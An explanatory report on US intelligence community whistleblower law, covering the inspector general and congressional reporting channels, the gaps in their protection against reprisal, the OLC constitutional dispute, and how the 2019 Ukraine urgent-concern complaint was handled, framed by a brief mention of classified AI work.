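# Whistleblowing in the US intelligence community: the reporting channels, their gaps, and what they would mean for a classified AI project

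## Why people who handle secrets need a separate way to report wrongdoing

Whistleblowers in the US intelligence community report wrongdoing from inside work that the government keeps secret. The community consists of 18 government agencies and offices, called elements. The best known are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The community is headed by a Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who answers to the President. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) is a legislative history from Congress's research service. It counts any employee or contractor of an element as a whistleblower if they report a reasonable belief that someone has broken a law or regulation, grossly mismanaged a program, wasted resources, abused authority or endangered public health and safety.

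That definition would fit a whistleblower in almost any department, but intelligence officers face tighter limits on whom they can tell. A meat inspector who finds falsified safety records can describe them to a reporter, a lawyer or a member of Congress, while an intelligence officer who finds an illegal surveillance program usually cannot describe it to any of them without disclosing secrets. Congress and several Presidents have therefore created special channels for such reports. People working on an advanced AI system would face the same limits if the government classified their work.

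### Secrets and who may see them

Classified information is information that the executive branch orders kept secret because its release could damage national defense or foreign relations. Presidents set the rules mainly by executive order. To see any of it, a person needs a security clearance, which is an official finding of eligibility, and most intelligence jobs require one. The person must also have a "need to know" the particular material. The most sensitive work is divided into compartments, which are open only to people on an approved list, so an officer may know nothing about the program of a colleague with the same clearance. These limits leave someone who suspects abuse with fewer people to ask for advice, sometimes only the people running the program.

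Going to the press is the riskiest way to report wrongdoing. The whistleblower protections do not cover it, as DeVine notes, and some unauthorized disclosures are crimes under the Espionage Act and related statutes. In the late 1990s the executive branch treated unapproved disclosures to Congress in much the same way. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The Disclosure to Congress Act of 1998* (1998), an employee who gave Congress classified information without prior approval risked a reprimand, suspension without pay, dismissal or the loss of a clearance. The committee hoped that a "safe harbor" in Congress would attract disclosures that might otherwise reach the media.

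### Inspectors general, the intelligence committees and the Gang of Eight

An inspector general is an internal watchdog who investigates an agency and reports to both its head and Congress. Congress created inspectors general in many departments in 1978 and gave the CIA one by statute in 1989. In 2010 it added the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG), within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI). Inspectors general work within the secrecy system, so they can read files that an outside investigator could not. They find facts and make recommendations, but the agency head decides what to do about them. According to DeVine, the DNI may also forbid the ICIG to start or finish an investigation if the DNI judges that necessary to protect vital national security interests, and must then explain the decision to Congress within seven days.

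The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, known as the intelligence committees, are mainly responsible for congressional oversight of intelligence agencies. They have to provide, behind closed doors, much of the scrutiny that other agencies get from newspapers and courts. The National Security Act requires intelligence agencies to keep the committees "fully and currently informed", with some allowance for protecting sources and methods.

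The President can further limit who in Congress is told about covert actions, which are operations abroad in which the United States hides its role. In extraordinary circumstances, the law lets the President tell only the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Most members of those committees then don't know about the operation, and an officer working on it cannot assume that a given member is allowed to hear about it.

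### The gap in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989

Most federal civil servants who report misconduct can rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. The Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024) describes how it works. Employees who face retaliation for a report take their case to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that investigates such claims. If the Special Counsel drops the case, or 120 days pass, they can take it themselves to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which works somewhat like a court for federal personnel disputes. The Board can order the agency to undo the harm and can discipline the official who caused it. Employees can appeal the Board's ruling to a federal court.

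Most intelligence staff get none of this. The U.S. Code excludes seven bodies by name: the CIA, the NSA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the Office of the DNI. (The FBI has a separate ban on reprisal.) The Code also lets the President exclude any other unit whose principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, as long as the decision comes before the disputed personnel action. Congress wrote the exclusion into the civil service law of 1978, as the Congressional Research Service (2005) recounted, and kept it in the 1989 Act.

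The Act covers an intelligence office inside a larger department, such as State, unless a President has decided to exclude it. No President had done so as of September 1998, according to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998). DeVine therefore slightly overstates the exclusion by applying it to the whole intelligence community. The Act also does not cover contractors' staff.

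The Act also limits what a covered employee may disclose and to whom, so removing the seven names from the list would not fix the problem. A public disclosure loses protection if an executive order requires the information to stay secret. The employee may take classified evidence to an inspector general or the Special Counsel. The Act protects a classified disclosure to Congress only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and the disclosure reveals no intelligence sources or methods. An NSA analyst who told a congressional committee about a classified NSA program would therefore be unprotected even if the Act covered the NSA.

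### Two jobs, built at different times

A channel for complaints involving secrets must get the information to someone with the power to act, without leaking it, and must protect the person who reports it from harm. In 1998 Congress passed a law that provided a secure way to report but neglected to protect the people who used it.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act (ICWPA) let employees and contractors report certain serious problems, legally termed "urgent concerns", to an inspector general for delivery to Congress's intelligence committees. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act (ICWPA)*, a guide for defense intelligence staff, warned that the Act grants them no special statutory protection despite its title. DeVine reads the Act the same way. But the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Whistleblower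 Protection Laws* says the Act gives employees a right to be free from retaliation. The Act's text better supports the warning. It lists reprisal among the urgent concerns that an employee may report and refers to bans on reprisal already in the laws on inspectors general, but it sets up no procedure for getting back a job or a clearance.

Congress knew that employees needed protection from reprisal. Before the vote, members and staff of the House committee asked junior and mid-level officers, and agency psychologists, what would bring people forward. They described a mechanism that ran through recognized channels in employees' own agencies, protected the secrets, and shielded employees from both official and unofficial harm to their careers. The Act supplied the channel and protected the secrets. The committee relied on the same channel to protect careers, since a threat of reprisal would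 count as an urgent concern and the agency head would have to pass the complaint to Congress. This gives little protection to someone whose agency head approves of the reprisal, or who has already lost their clearance.

Later laws added the missing protections in pieces. The dates and steps here follow DeVine's history.

| Year | Law or order | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act | Opened a route for complaints to reach the intelligence committees, with no remedy for reprisal |
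| 2010 | Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2010 | Created the ICIG and forbade, in general terms, reprisal for complaints to that office |
| 2012 | Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19) | Forbade reprisal through jobs or security clearances, by order of President Obama |
| 2014 | Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2014 | Put those protections into statute and covered reports made to the intelligence committees |
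| 2018 | FISA Amendments Reauthorization Act of 2017 | Extended protection against reprisal to contractors' staff |
| 2022 | Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022 | Gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern |
| 2023 | Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023 (signed in December 2022) | Dropped the rule that an urgent concern must involve classified information |

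The route created in 1998 gave employees a lawful way to reach Congress, but the first detailed rules against reprisal came only in 2012. An employee who used the route in 2005, for example, therefore had no specific protection against reprisal.

### The constitutional dispute behind the 1998 law

The route came out of a dispute between Congress and the executive branch over who controls secrets. Until the mid-1990s the two branches had an unwritten understanding. Managers might discourage staff from approaching the intelligence committees directly, but as far as the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence knew, they did not punish those who did. Then a panel reviewing the case of a State Department official accused of giving secrets to a member of the House committee sought advice from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose legal opinions bind the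 executive branch. In November 1996 the OLC replied that no act of Congress could give lower-ranking staff a right to share national security information with a member of Congress without official authorization.

The Senate voted 98 to 1 the next year for a provision directing the President to tell employees that they could take classified evidence of wrongdoing to Congress. The Clinton administration threatened a veto, and House and Senate negotiators replaced the provision with a non-binding statement. In March 1998 the Senate voted 93 to 1 for a narrower bill, S. 1668, which covered only intelligence staff, and the administration then threatened a veto again.

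The Department of Justice's *Whistleblower Protections for Classified Disclosures* (1998) is OLC's fullest defense of its position. Randolph Moss, a deputy head of the office, gave it as testimony to the House committee in May 1998, and OLC published it in volume 22 of its opinions. Moss started from OLC's view that the President's constitutional roles as Commander in Chief and Chief Executive carry authority over who sees national security secrets. He accepted that Congress has a real interest in evidence of misconduct, but he argued that someone acting for and answerable to the President had to decide whether and how a given secret went to Congress. He objected that S. 1668 would let any covered employee make that decision alone, whatever the damage, and would fix in advance a balance between secrecy and oversight that the two branches had always negotiated case by case. Moss argued that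 the bill failed even the Supreme Court's most lenient test for such conflicts, which is whether a law prevents the executive from doing its constitutional work.

Two scholars, Peter Raven-Hansen and Louis Fisher, applied the same test in their testimony to the Senate committee and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that the Constitution does not expressly give the President control of national security information. The President's power is implied, and Congress has implied powers over the same subject, which it had used many times to require information from Presidents. In their view, telling a cleared committee about wrongdoing does not stop the President from commanding the armed forces or conducting diplomacy, and Congress's need for the evidence would justify any remaining intrusion on the President's power.

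OLC's precedents are weaker than its tone suggests. Its leading historical example dates from 1792, when the House asked for papers on a failed military expedition and President Washington's cabinet advised that he could withhold any whose release would harm the public. The cabinet found nothing that needed withholding, and Washington handed the papers over. In that case, and in the disputes of 1794 and 1796 that Moss also cited, a chamber of Congress demanded documents. None involved a subordinate volunteering evidence of misconduct. Moss also relied on *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 case in which the Supreme Court traced the President's control of secrets to the Constitution. The question in *Egan* was whether a personnel board could review the loss of a security clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* classes the Court's language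 about presidential control as dicta, remarks that do not settle a legal question.

Porter Goss, who chaired the House intelligence committee, introduced a bill to avoid the constitutional objection. It sent complaints through an inspector general and then the agency head. His first draft contained a "holdback" clause, which let the agency head, in exceptional cases, refuse to forward a complaint and bar the employee from going to the committees directly. The agency head had to give the committees the reasons. Moss called the House bill constitutional because of that clause. Other officials offered practical reasons to keep it. The CIA's general counsel pointed out that a whistleblower might reveal to the full committees a covert action known only to the Gang of Eight, or tip off a suspected spy. A State Department lawyer recalled Henry Kissinger's secret talks with China, which a leak could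 have wrecked.

Although Goss's committee found these examples compelling, it removed the clause because it did not want a statute to acknowledge a power to block disclosures to Congress. It kept the path through the agency head, which it borrowed from the Inspector General Act of 1978. The House version of that law had required inspectors general to report serious problems straight to Congress. The Justice Department objected on constitutional grounds, and the Senate routed the reports through the agency head, who would pass them on with comments.

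Each side got something from this design. The executive branch hears of a complaint before Congress does, can attach its own comments and can negotiate over sensitive details. It also issues instructions, called security direction, on how a complainant may contact the committees without exposing secrets. Congress got a requirement that the agency head forward the complaint, with no written power to refuse, and a conditional right for the employee to approach the committees if the inspector general failed to send it on. Neither side gave up its theory. In the findings of the *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998), Congress used the executive branch's own phrase to assert that it has a "need to know" of wrongdoing, and declared that "no basis in law exists for requiring prior authorization" when employees take such information to the intelligence committees. The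 Act also bars courts from reviewing what an inspector general or agency head does under it, so a judge was unlikely ever to decide who was right.

President Clinton signed the Act on October 20, 1998, and restated the missing clause in his *Statement on Signing the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1999* (Clinton, 1998). He wrote that the law did not constrain his authority to control the disclosure of certain classified information to Congress. He expected agency heads to "defer, limit, or preclude" disclosure in exceptional circumstances and then to contact the committees promptly. Employees could read in the statute that the agency head "shall" forward a credible complaint, but a government lawyer could conclude from the signing statement that the agency head might refuse.

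Later administrations maintained the claim. The Justice Department restated it to Congress in 2009, under President Obama, according to the Law Library of Congress' *Congressional Access to National Security* (2009). In a June 2011 opinion, reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *OLC Opinion Notes Role for Congress in Classification*, OLC softened the claim slightly, writing that the President's authority over secrets did not mean that Congress "entirely lacks authority" to pass laws touching on their disclosure. The Supreme Court has never directly addressed how far Congress may go, according to the Congressional Research Service.

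## How a complaint travels from an employee to Congress

An intelligence employee who wants to report a serious problem to Congress still follows the route set in 1998, which goes through an inspector general and then the agency head. Congress has amended the details several times, most recently in December 2024, and some official guidance does not yet reflect the changes. PolicyRisk, a website that republishes federal statutes, has the current wording in *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* for the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) and in *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* for most other inspectors general in the intelligence community.

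### Three statutes and who may use them

The procedure appears in three parallel statutes because the inspectors general work under different laws.

| Who employs the person | Who takes the complaint | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Any element of the intelligence community, or its contractor | ICIG | 50 U.S.C. 3033(k)(5) |
| CIA | CIA Inspector General | 50 U.S.C. 3517(d)(5) |
| Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, National Reconnaissance Office or NSA, or their contractors | Defense Department Inspector General, or the agency's own inspector general acting for that office | 5 U.S.C. 416 |
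| FBI, or its contractor | Justice Department Inspector General | 5 U.S.C. 416 |
| Another unit that the President has classed as mainly doing foreign intelligence or counterintelligence | The inspector general responsible for that unit | 5 U.S.C. 416 |

The rows overlap, which means many employees can choose between inspectors general. An NSA analyst can go to the NSA's inspector general, the Defense Department's or the ICIG. The choice also determines which official handles the complaint next, since the CIA's inspector general reports to the CIA Director and the ICIG reports to the DNI. A CIA officer with a complaint about the Director therefore has a reason to choose the ICIG. The ICIG is the only inspector general available to staff in the DNI's office.

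The DoD Office of Inspector General told employees in 2016 that the Defense Department's route covers only the four agencies in the table and excludes the military services and combatant commands. An analyst in Army intelligence, which is a separate element of the intelligence community, would have to use the ICIG.

Employees on loan to an element may use the procedure. Since December 2024, former employees may also use it for complaints that concern their time on the job. People who work with intelligence secrets for an employer outside the community may not use it. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026, describes a complaint from one such person, who alleged that a defense contractor had used top secret information to make products that it sold to foreign militaries as "open-source intelligence".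 The ICIG ruled that the complainant lacked standing and referred the matter to the Defense Department's watchdog and two law enforcement agencies.

### What counts as an urgent concern

An urgent concern is any one of these:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or executive order, or deficiency in the way the federal government funds, administers or operates an intelligence activity, provided that it is a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy;
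- a false statement to Congress, or a willful withholding from it, on a material fact about the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity;
- reprisal, or a threat of reprisal, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern through this procedure.

The exclusion for policy differences keeps officers from using the channel to reargue decisions they lost. An officer who thinks a drone campaign creates more enemies than it kills has a policy disagreement, while falsifying the campaign's casualty counts would be an abuse. Complaints that a lawful program is reckless are harder to classify, because a judgment about acceptable risk can be seen as a policy difference or as a report of abuse. The exclusion does not apply to lying to Congress, which qualifies even when the subject is political. Lying to the public qualifies only if it is also a serious abuse or a breach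 of law.

Most workplace disputes also fall outside the definition of an urgent concern. One complainant in the ICIG's 2026 report alleged that an agency's equal-opportunity office had mishandled a discrimination complaint and leaked protected information, which led to a worse performance review. The ICIG called this an individual employment grievance, unrelated to the running of an intelligence activity. The definition does include reprisal, but only for reporting an urgent concern through the statutory procedure, so punishment for raising the same problem with a supervisor does not qualify.

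When Congress dropped the classified-information condition in December 2022, it also stopped requiring that complaints to the ICIG concern an activity within the DNI's responsibility and authority. DeVine explains that employees can now complain to the ICIG about a national security problem in an intelligence activity that the DNI does not oversee.

An employee could easily miss these changes. Four days after making them, Congress re-enacted the whole inspector general law using text last updated in October 2021. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community* therefore still shows the old definition, with the amendments in a note below it. DeVine treats the new definition as substantively the same under all three statutes. But the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's staff guidance page, *Making Lawful Disclosures*, still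 limits the main category to activities "involving classified information". An employee who relied on that page might not report an abuse that now qualifies even though it involves no classified information.

### From the complaint to the committees

The employee must complain in writing. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community provides a form to download, fill in and email. If the employee cannot submit a written complaint, the inspector general must write down a spoken complaint and treat it as a written one.

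The December 2024 amendments also cover employees who come across evidence in a compartment they never had permission to enter. Giving that evidence to an inspector general no longer breaches a nondisclosure agreement or the secrecy laws, as long as the employee follows the security rules for the handover. The employee can still be punished for taking documents home or storing them carelessly.

The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. That period used to begin when the complaint arrived, but since December 2024 it has begun when the employee confirms to the inspector general that they intend to report the matter to Congress. The law that made this change also revised the CIA's statute, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Inspector General for Agency*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures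 for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* still gives the old starting point.

The new rule gives employees more control over whether a complaint becomes a formal report to Congress. It also lets an inspector general hold an unconfirmed complaint indefinitely, because Congress set no deadline for asking the employee to confirm. An employee who wants to avoid this delay would be wise to state in the complaint that they intend to report to Congress. Withdrawing that intention ends the procedure. One complainant withdrew during the period covered by the ICIG's 2026 report, though the office kept the allegations under separate review.

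After the decision, the inspector general sends the complaint to the agency head, who has seven calendar days to forward it to both intelligence committees and may attach comments. The inspector general must tell the employee about each action within three days.

Suppose an NSA analyst believes that a surveillance program is reading Americans' messages without legal authority. The analyst files a complaint with the ICIG on March 1 and confirms the same day that it is meant for Congress. If the ICIG finds it credible and everyone uses all the time allowed, the complaint reaches the committees on March 21.

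| Latest date | Step | How one official could stop or slow it |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The analyst files and confirms | The ICIG could treat an unclear confirmation as not starting the clock |
| March 14 | The ICIG decides on credibility and sends the complaint to the DNI | The ICIG could find it not urgent or not credible |
| March 21 | The DNI forwards it to both committees | The DNI could miss the date or refuse |

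If the analyst did not confirm until March 20, the last two dates would move to April 2 and April 9. Filing with the NSA's inspector general could also add time, because that official has seven days to pass the complaint to the Defense Department's inspector general.

Fourteen days is a short time to investigate an allegation about a secret program. The law entitles the ICIG to records at any level of classification, but the office has no direct technical access to most records held outside the DNI's office. According to its 2026 report, the office faces "substantive delays" in getting information and must often rely on parts of an agency that may be close to, or even led by, the people under suspicion. In one case the ICIG ruled that a complaint about abuse of authority was not an urgent concern, partly because nothing corroborated it, then received further evidence after the 14 days had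 ended. The office could still pursue the matter under its general powers, but those powers do not get a complaint to Congress within a week.

The DNI's step is mandatory on paper, although Presidents since Clinton have claimed a power to withhold some information. *SSCI Could Shake Up the Intelligence Community's Whistleblowing System*, a Just Security analysis by two whistleblower specialists, points out that employees gain a right to approach the committees when the inspector general fails to act, but not when the agency head fails to. The complaint then depends on the inspector general, who must notify the committees of any unresolved difference with the DNI, as the ICIG did in 2019. The two specialists objected that Congress should not have to rely on one office's willingness to keep a complaint moving.

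### When the inspector general does not send the complaint on

The employee may contact one or both committees directly if the inspector general does not find the complaint credible or does not pass it to the agency head accurately. The employee must first send the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact Congress. The employee must then get instructions from the agency head, again through the inspector general, on how to contact the committees securely, and follow them. The agency head therefore learns of the allegation before Congress does, even when it is about the agency head.

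Congress set no deadline for the DNI to give security direction, as The Debrief's *Whistleblower Complaint Shakes Intelligence Community Amid Allegations of Wrongdoing* points out. If the ICIG rejected the NSA analyst's complaint on March 14 and the analyst gave notice two days later, the DNI would not have to reply by any particular date. The analyst could only wait or go outside the procedure. In 2021 the Senate intelligence committee approved a bill that would have let employees contact Congress anyway if the direction never came or was inadequate. The bill would also have placed security officers in the inspectors general's offices to advise employees on what they could disclose. Neither provision is in the current statutes.

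An employee whose complaint the inspector general finds "not urgent" may not get even this far. In the flowchart in the ICIG's 2026 report, the first test is whether a complaint meets the definition of an urgent concern, and the second is whether it appears credible. A complaint that fails the second test can still go to the committees with security direction, but the flowchart shows the process as complete for one that fails the first.

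The statute is less clear. It lets employees contact the intelligence committees directly whenever the inspector general does not transmit a complaint, and the ICIG does not transmit complaints that fall outside the definition of an urgent concern. DeVine concludes from the 1998 Act and its findings that Congress wanted employees to be able to go to the committees even after a ruling that their concern was not urgent. The ICIG can answer that the whole procedure exists for urgent concerns and that Congress gave inspectors general sole authority to decide which concerns are urgent. DeVine's reading fits the 1998 Act's stated purpose better, but the ICIG's reading determines how complaints are handled today.

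The order of the tests matters because an inspector general can let doubts about the evidence influence the ruling on whether a complaint meets the definition of an urgent concern. One complainant alleged that an intelligence employee had violated Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work, by telling a subordinate to collect intelligence on Americans. If true, that would seem to be a serious violation. The ICIG ruled that the complaint was not an urgent concern because no collection had taken place, witnesses contradicted the complainant, no records supported the account, and any such instruction might have been only a discussion. Most of these reasons concern whether the allegation was true. If the ICIG had found the complaint urgent but not credible, then under the flowchart the complainant would still have had a way to take it to Congress.

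Read literally, the statutes would send Congress more complaints than it now gets. As first enacted, the CIA's statute required the inspector general to send the Director only credible complaints, according to the amendment history that Counsel Stack reproduces. Congress rewrote that sentence in 2001. The inspector general must now send the complaint and the credibility decision, whether or not the complaint was found credible, and the agency head must forward whatever the inspector general sends. Under that reading, even complaints judged not credible would reach the committees within a week. But DeVine's account of the procedure and the ICIG's flowchart both show only credible complaints going forward automatically.

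### Ways around an official who stalls

An agency head who decides that a complaint would create a personal conflict of interest must return it to the inspector general. The inspector general then sends it to the DNI and, if the agency belongs to the Defense Department, to the Secretary of Defense as well. Each recipient must forward it to Congress within seven days. The CIA's statute and 5 U.S.C. 416 both include this procedure, but only the agency head can declare the conflict. The ICIG's statute has no such procedure, so a DNI who is the subject of a complaint keeps control of both the forwarding and the security direction.

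An employee who has submitted a complaint needs nobody's permission to tell any member of either intelligence committee, or a member of its staff, that they have done so and on what date. The NSA analyst could call a committee aide on March 2, and by late March the aide would know to ask why nothing had arrived. But this right covers only the complaint's existence and date, so the aide would have to decide how hard to press without knowing whether it concerns illegal surveillance or a quarrel over an expense claim. The leaders of either committee can also request the report of an ICIG investigation, which the DNI must then hand over.

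All three statutes bar judicial review, so the analyst could not sue to make the DNI forward the complaint, to get a date for security direction, or to overturn a finding that the concern was not urgent. Congress has to enforce the deadlines, but it may not know that an official has missed one.

### How often employees use the route

Few employees use the Act. Aftergood (2014), in *Intelligence Whistleblower Law Has Been Used Infrequently*, quotes the first official count, which Roslyn Mazer, then inspector general of the DNI's office, sent to Congress in October 2009. Since January 1999, four inspectors general had received ten complaints under the Act, four each at the CIA and the Defense Department and one each at the Justice Department and the DNI's office. The CIA and Defense offices judged three complaints to be credible urgent concerns and notified Congress of them. Mazer listed six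 more as not credible, which leaves one unexplained. Her wording does not match another figure in circulation, of four credible complaints. The inspectors general did not consider any of the ten fraudulent or made in bad faith.

By 2016 the House intelligence committee alone was receiving dozens of whistleblower complaints a year, according to The Intercept's *House Intelligence Panel Gets Dozens of Whistleblower Complaints Every Year* (2016). That is far more than ten in a decade. Some probably did not fit the definition of an urgent concern, but the gap suggests that many people preferred to approach the committee without going through their agency.

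The ICIG has also handled few urgent concern cases recently. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) lists three from October 2024 to March 2025. From October 2025 to March 2026, the office received seven, from a community it estimates at about 120,000 employees, contractors and military personnel. It rejected three as not urgent and two because the complainants lacked standing. One complainant withdrew, and one case was still open at the end of March 2026. None of the seven had reached the DNI or Congress by then.

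The office's general hotline is much busier. It received 663 contacts in fiscal year 2019 and 2,432 in 2024. In the six months to March 2026 it received 1,177, and the office classed 318 of them as complaints. Of those complaints, 111 came from staff of the DNI's office, 101 from members of the public, 17 from NSA staff and 14 from CIA staff. The large agencies have their own inspectors general, which probably explains much of the difference.

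Nobody has published a reliable current total of complaints for the whole intelligence community. A 2019 law required the ICIG to set up a system through which other inspectors general would notify it of whistleblower complaints about programs under the DNI. More than six years later, according to the 2026 report, the ICIG was still relying on reports that staff compiled by hand from the few offices that took part. Until the system works, the ICIG cannot tell whether there are few urgent concerns because serious problems are rare or because employees distrust the channel.

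## Who decides what counts as an urgent concern: the 2019 Ukraine complaint

The best-known urgent concern complaint reached Congress more than three weeks late because executive branch lawyers had concluded that it was not an urgent concern. In it, an intelligence employee accused President Trump of pressing Ukraine's president to help him win re-election. The statute required the Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) to decide whether a complaint appeared credible, but in 2019 it did not specify who would decide whether a complaint met the definition of an urgent concern. The ICIG believed that the decision was his, but the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) believed that the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) could also check the complaint against the definition and withhold it from Congress if it did not qualify.

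### From the call to the release

On July 25, 2019, Trump spoke by phone with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, while about a dozen officials listened from the White House. At least a week earlier, Trump had put a hold on about $400 million in military aid to Ukraine, according to press reports cited in *Interfering with the Watchman* (Coogle, 2020), a law review essay on the dispute.

On August 12 an intelligence employee who had worked on loan at the White House filed a complaint with the ICIG, Michael Atkinson. The employee had not heard the call but, relying on accounts from White House officials, alleged that Trump had asked Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the 2020 election, and his son Hunter. According to the complaint, Trump also asked for help finding out whether the interference in the 2016 US election had started in Ukraine, and wanted Ukrainian investigators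 to meet his personal lawyer, Rudy Giuliani, and Attorney General William Barr. The complaint also covered the suspended aid and alleged that White House officials had put the transcript of the call on a computer system reserved for "codeword" intelligence, which is among the most restricted material the government holds.

Atkinson used all 14 days the law allowed. On August 26 he sent the complaint to Joseph Maguire, the acting DNI, with a finding that it was an urgent concern and appeared credible. Maguire then had until September 2 to forward it to the intelligence committees. He first asked the White House Counsel's Office whether executive privilege, the President's claimed right to keep some communications from Congress, covered the call. According to DeVine, the lawyers told him that the privilege covered much of the call. Maguire's office also asked OLC whether the complaint met the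 definition of an urgent concern. On September 3, one day after the deadline, OLC replied that the complaint did not meet the definition and that Maguire had no duty to forward it.

Atkinson told the House intelligence committee on September 9 that the complaint existed, without describing its subject. In the same notice, he pointed out that Maguire was departing from past practice (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). In earlier cases, the DNI had directed the ICIG to send complaints to the committees even though the ICIG had found that they were not urgent concerns.

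Adam Schiff, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, subpoenaed Maguire on September 13. The general counsel of the DNI's office wrote back the same day, disputing Schiff's claim that the statute required the DNI to forward everything the ICIG transmitted (ODNI 2019). Atkinson had asked Maguire for permission to tell the committees at least the general subject of the complaint, and Maguire had not given it. By September 17, Atkinson had concluded that they were at an impasse.

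The press then reported that the complaint concerned Ukraine and a presidential phone call. Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry on September 24, and the White House released its record of the call the next day. Maguire sent the complaint to the committees on September 25, according to DeVine, or on the morning of September 26, according to Coogle. The House committee published a redacted copy on September 26 and questioned Maguire in public. The House impeached Trump in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

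### How OLC read the statute

The definition of an urgent concern was narrower in 2019 than it is now. The problem had to relate to "the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" within the DNI's "responsibility and authority", and it had to involve classified information. The Office of Legal Counsel's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019), signed by the office's head, Steven Engel, argued that the complaint did not meet this definition.

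Engel first argued that the President is not part of the intelligence community, because Congress defined the community by listing its members and the list leaves out the Executive Office of the President. He added that the DNI works under the President's direction, so it would be odd to treat the President's conduct as something the DNI supervises.

The statute did not define "intelligence activity". Because the activity had to be one for which the DNI was responsible, Engel took the phrase to mean the intelligence gathering, counterintelligence and operations that the intelligence community carries out. He found the same usage elsewhere in the National Security Act and in Executive Order 12333. He classed a President's conversation with a foreign leader as diplomacy. Nobody on the call was running an intelligence operation, and the complainant had learned of the call from White House officials.

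Atkinson had argued that the DNI was responsible for protecting elections from foreign interference. Engel doubted this but said that even if it were true, it would not change the result, because an inspector general reviews how an agency does its job and does not take over the job. He cited a 2001 federal appeals court ruling that the Transportation Department's inspector general had overstepped by joining one of the department's routine investigations. By the same logic, Atkinson could examine how well the DNI dealt with election interference but could not investigate the interference itself.

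The last part of Engel's argument was that each step in the statute depends on the one before it. An employee may report an urgent concern, the ICIG assesses a complaint reported under that provision, and the DNI forwards to Congress what the ICIG transmits. Engel wrote that every step needed a "sound jurisdictional foundation". If a complaint was not an urgent concern, he argued, the ICIG had no duty to send it to the DNI, and the DNI had no duty to send it to Congress.

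Engel accepted that people outside the intelligence community could sometimes cause an urgent concern, for example by conspiring with an intelligence officer or defrauding an intelligence agency. He also pointed to another route for the allegations, through the Justice Department. Federal law requires agencies to report possible crimes by government employees to the Attorney General, so the complaint had gone to the department's Criminal Division. DeVine reports that the division closed the matter that September after finding no violation of campaign finance law. But this route does not include notice to Congress, and in this case the complaint had named the Attorney General, who heads the department.

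### The inspectors general object

Atkinson had set out his legal grounds in his August 26 letter to Maguire. Executive Order 12333 requires the intelligence community, under the DNI's leadership, to protect the country against foreign intelligence activities. An order Trump signed in 2018 requires the DNI to report after each federal election on any sign of foreign interference. On July 19, six days before the call, the DNI's office had also created a post to coordinate work on election threats. Atkinson added that a senior official who sought foreign help in an election might face serious counterintelligence risks, presumably because the foreign government could then use this to pressure the official.

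Atkinson repeated the argument to OLC on September 17 and wrote to the House committee the same day. In his letter to the committee (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019), he accepted that the decision bound him, though he disagreed with it. He reported that Maguire did not seem to intend to tell the complainant how to contact the committees securely, and suggested that there might be a "gap in the law". The complainant could have approached the committees if Atkinson had rejected the complaint, but had no such right once Atkinson had sent it to Maguire and Maguire had declined to forward it.

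Atkinson also worried about reprisal. Maguire had personally promised to protect the complainant, but the complainant could not enforce that promise. If the complaint had never legally been an urgent concern, it was unclear whether the protections for people who report urgent concerns applied.

On October 22, about 70 federal inspectors general signed a letter to Engel from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency in support of the intelligence community's inspector general. The Washington Times (2019) reported that they called the opinion "wrong as a matter of law and policy" and asked OLC to withdraw or modify it. The council's chair, Michael Horowitz, was the Justice Department's own inspector general.

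The blog post *DOJ's Inspector General (and 70 Colleagues) Says DOJ's Lawyers Fucked Up* (emptywheel, 2019) quotes the council's letter at length. The council's main legal argument was that an inspector general who finds a complaint credible under this procedure has "necessarily" also found that it involves an urgent concern. The agency head "shall" then forward it, which the council took to mean that nobody may second-guess the inspector general. The complainant had also alleged that officials misused an intelligence computer system to hide the transcript. The council argued, though Atkinson had not, that this was a problem in the DNI's own field, the handling of classified information.

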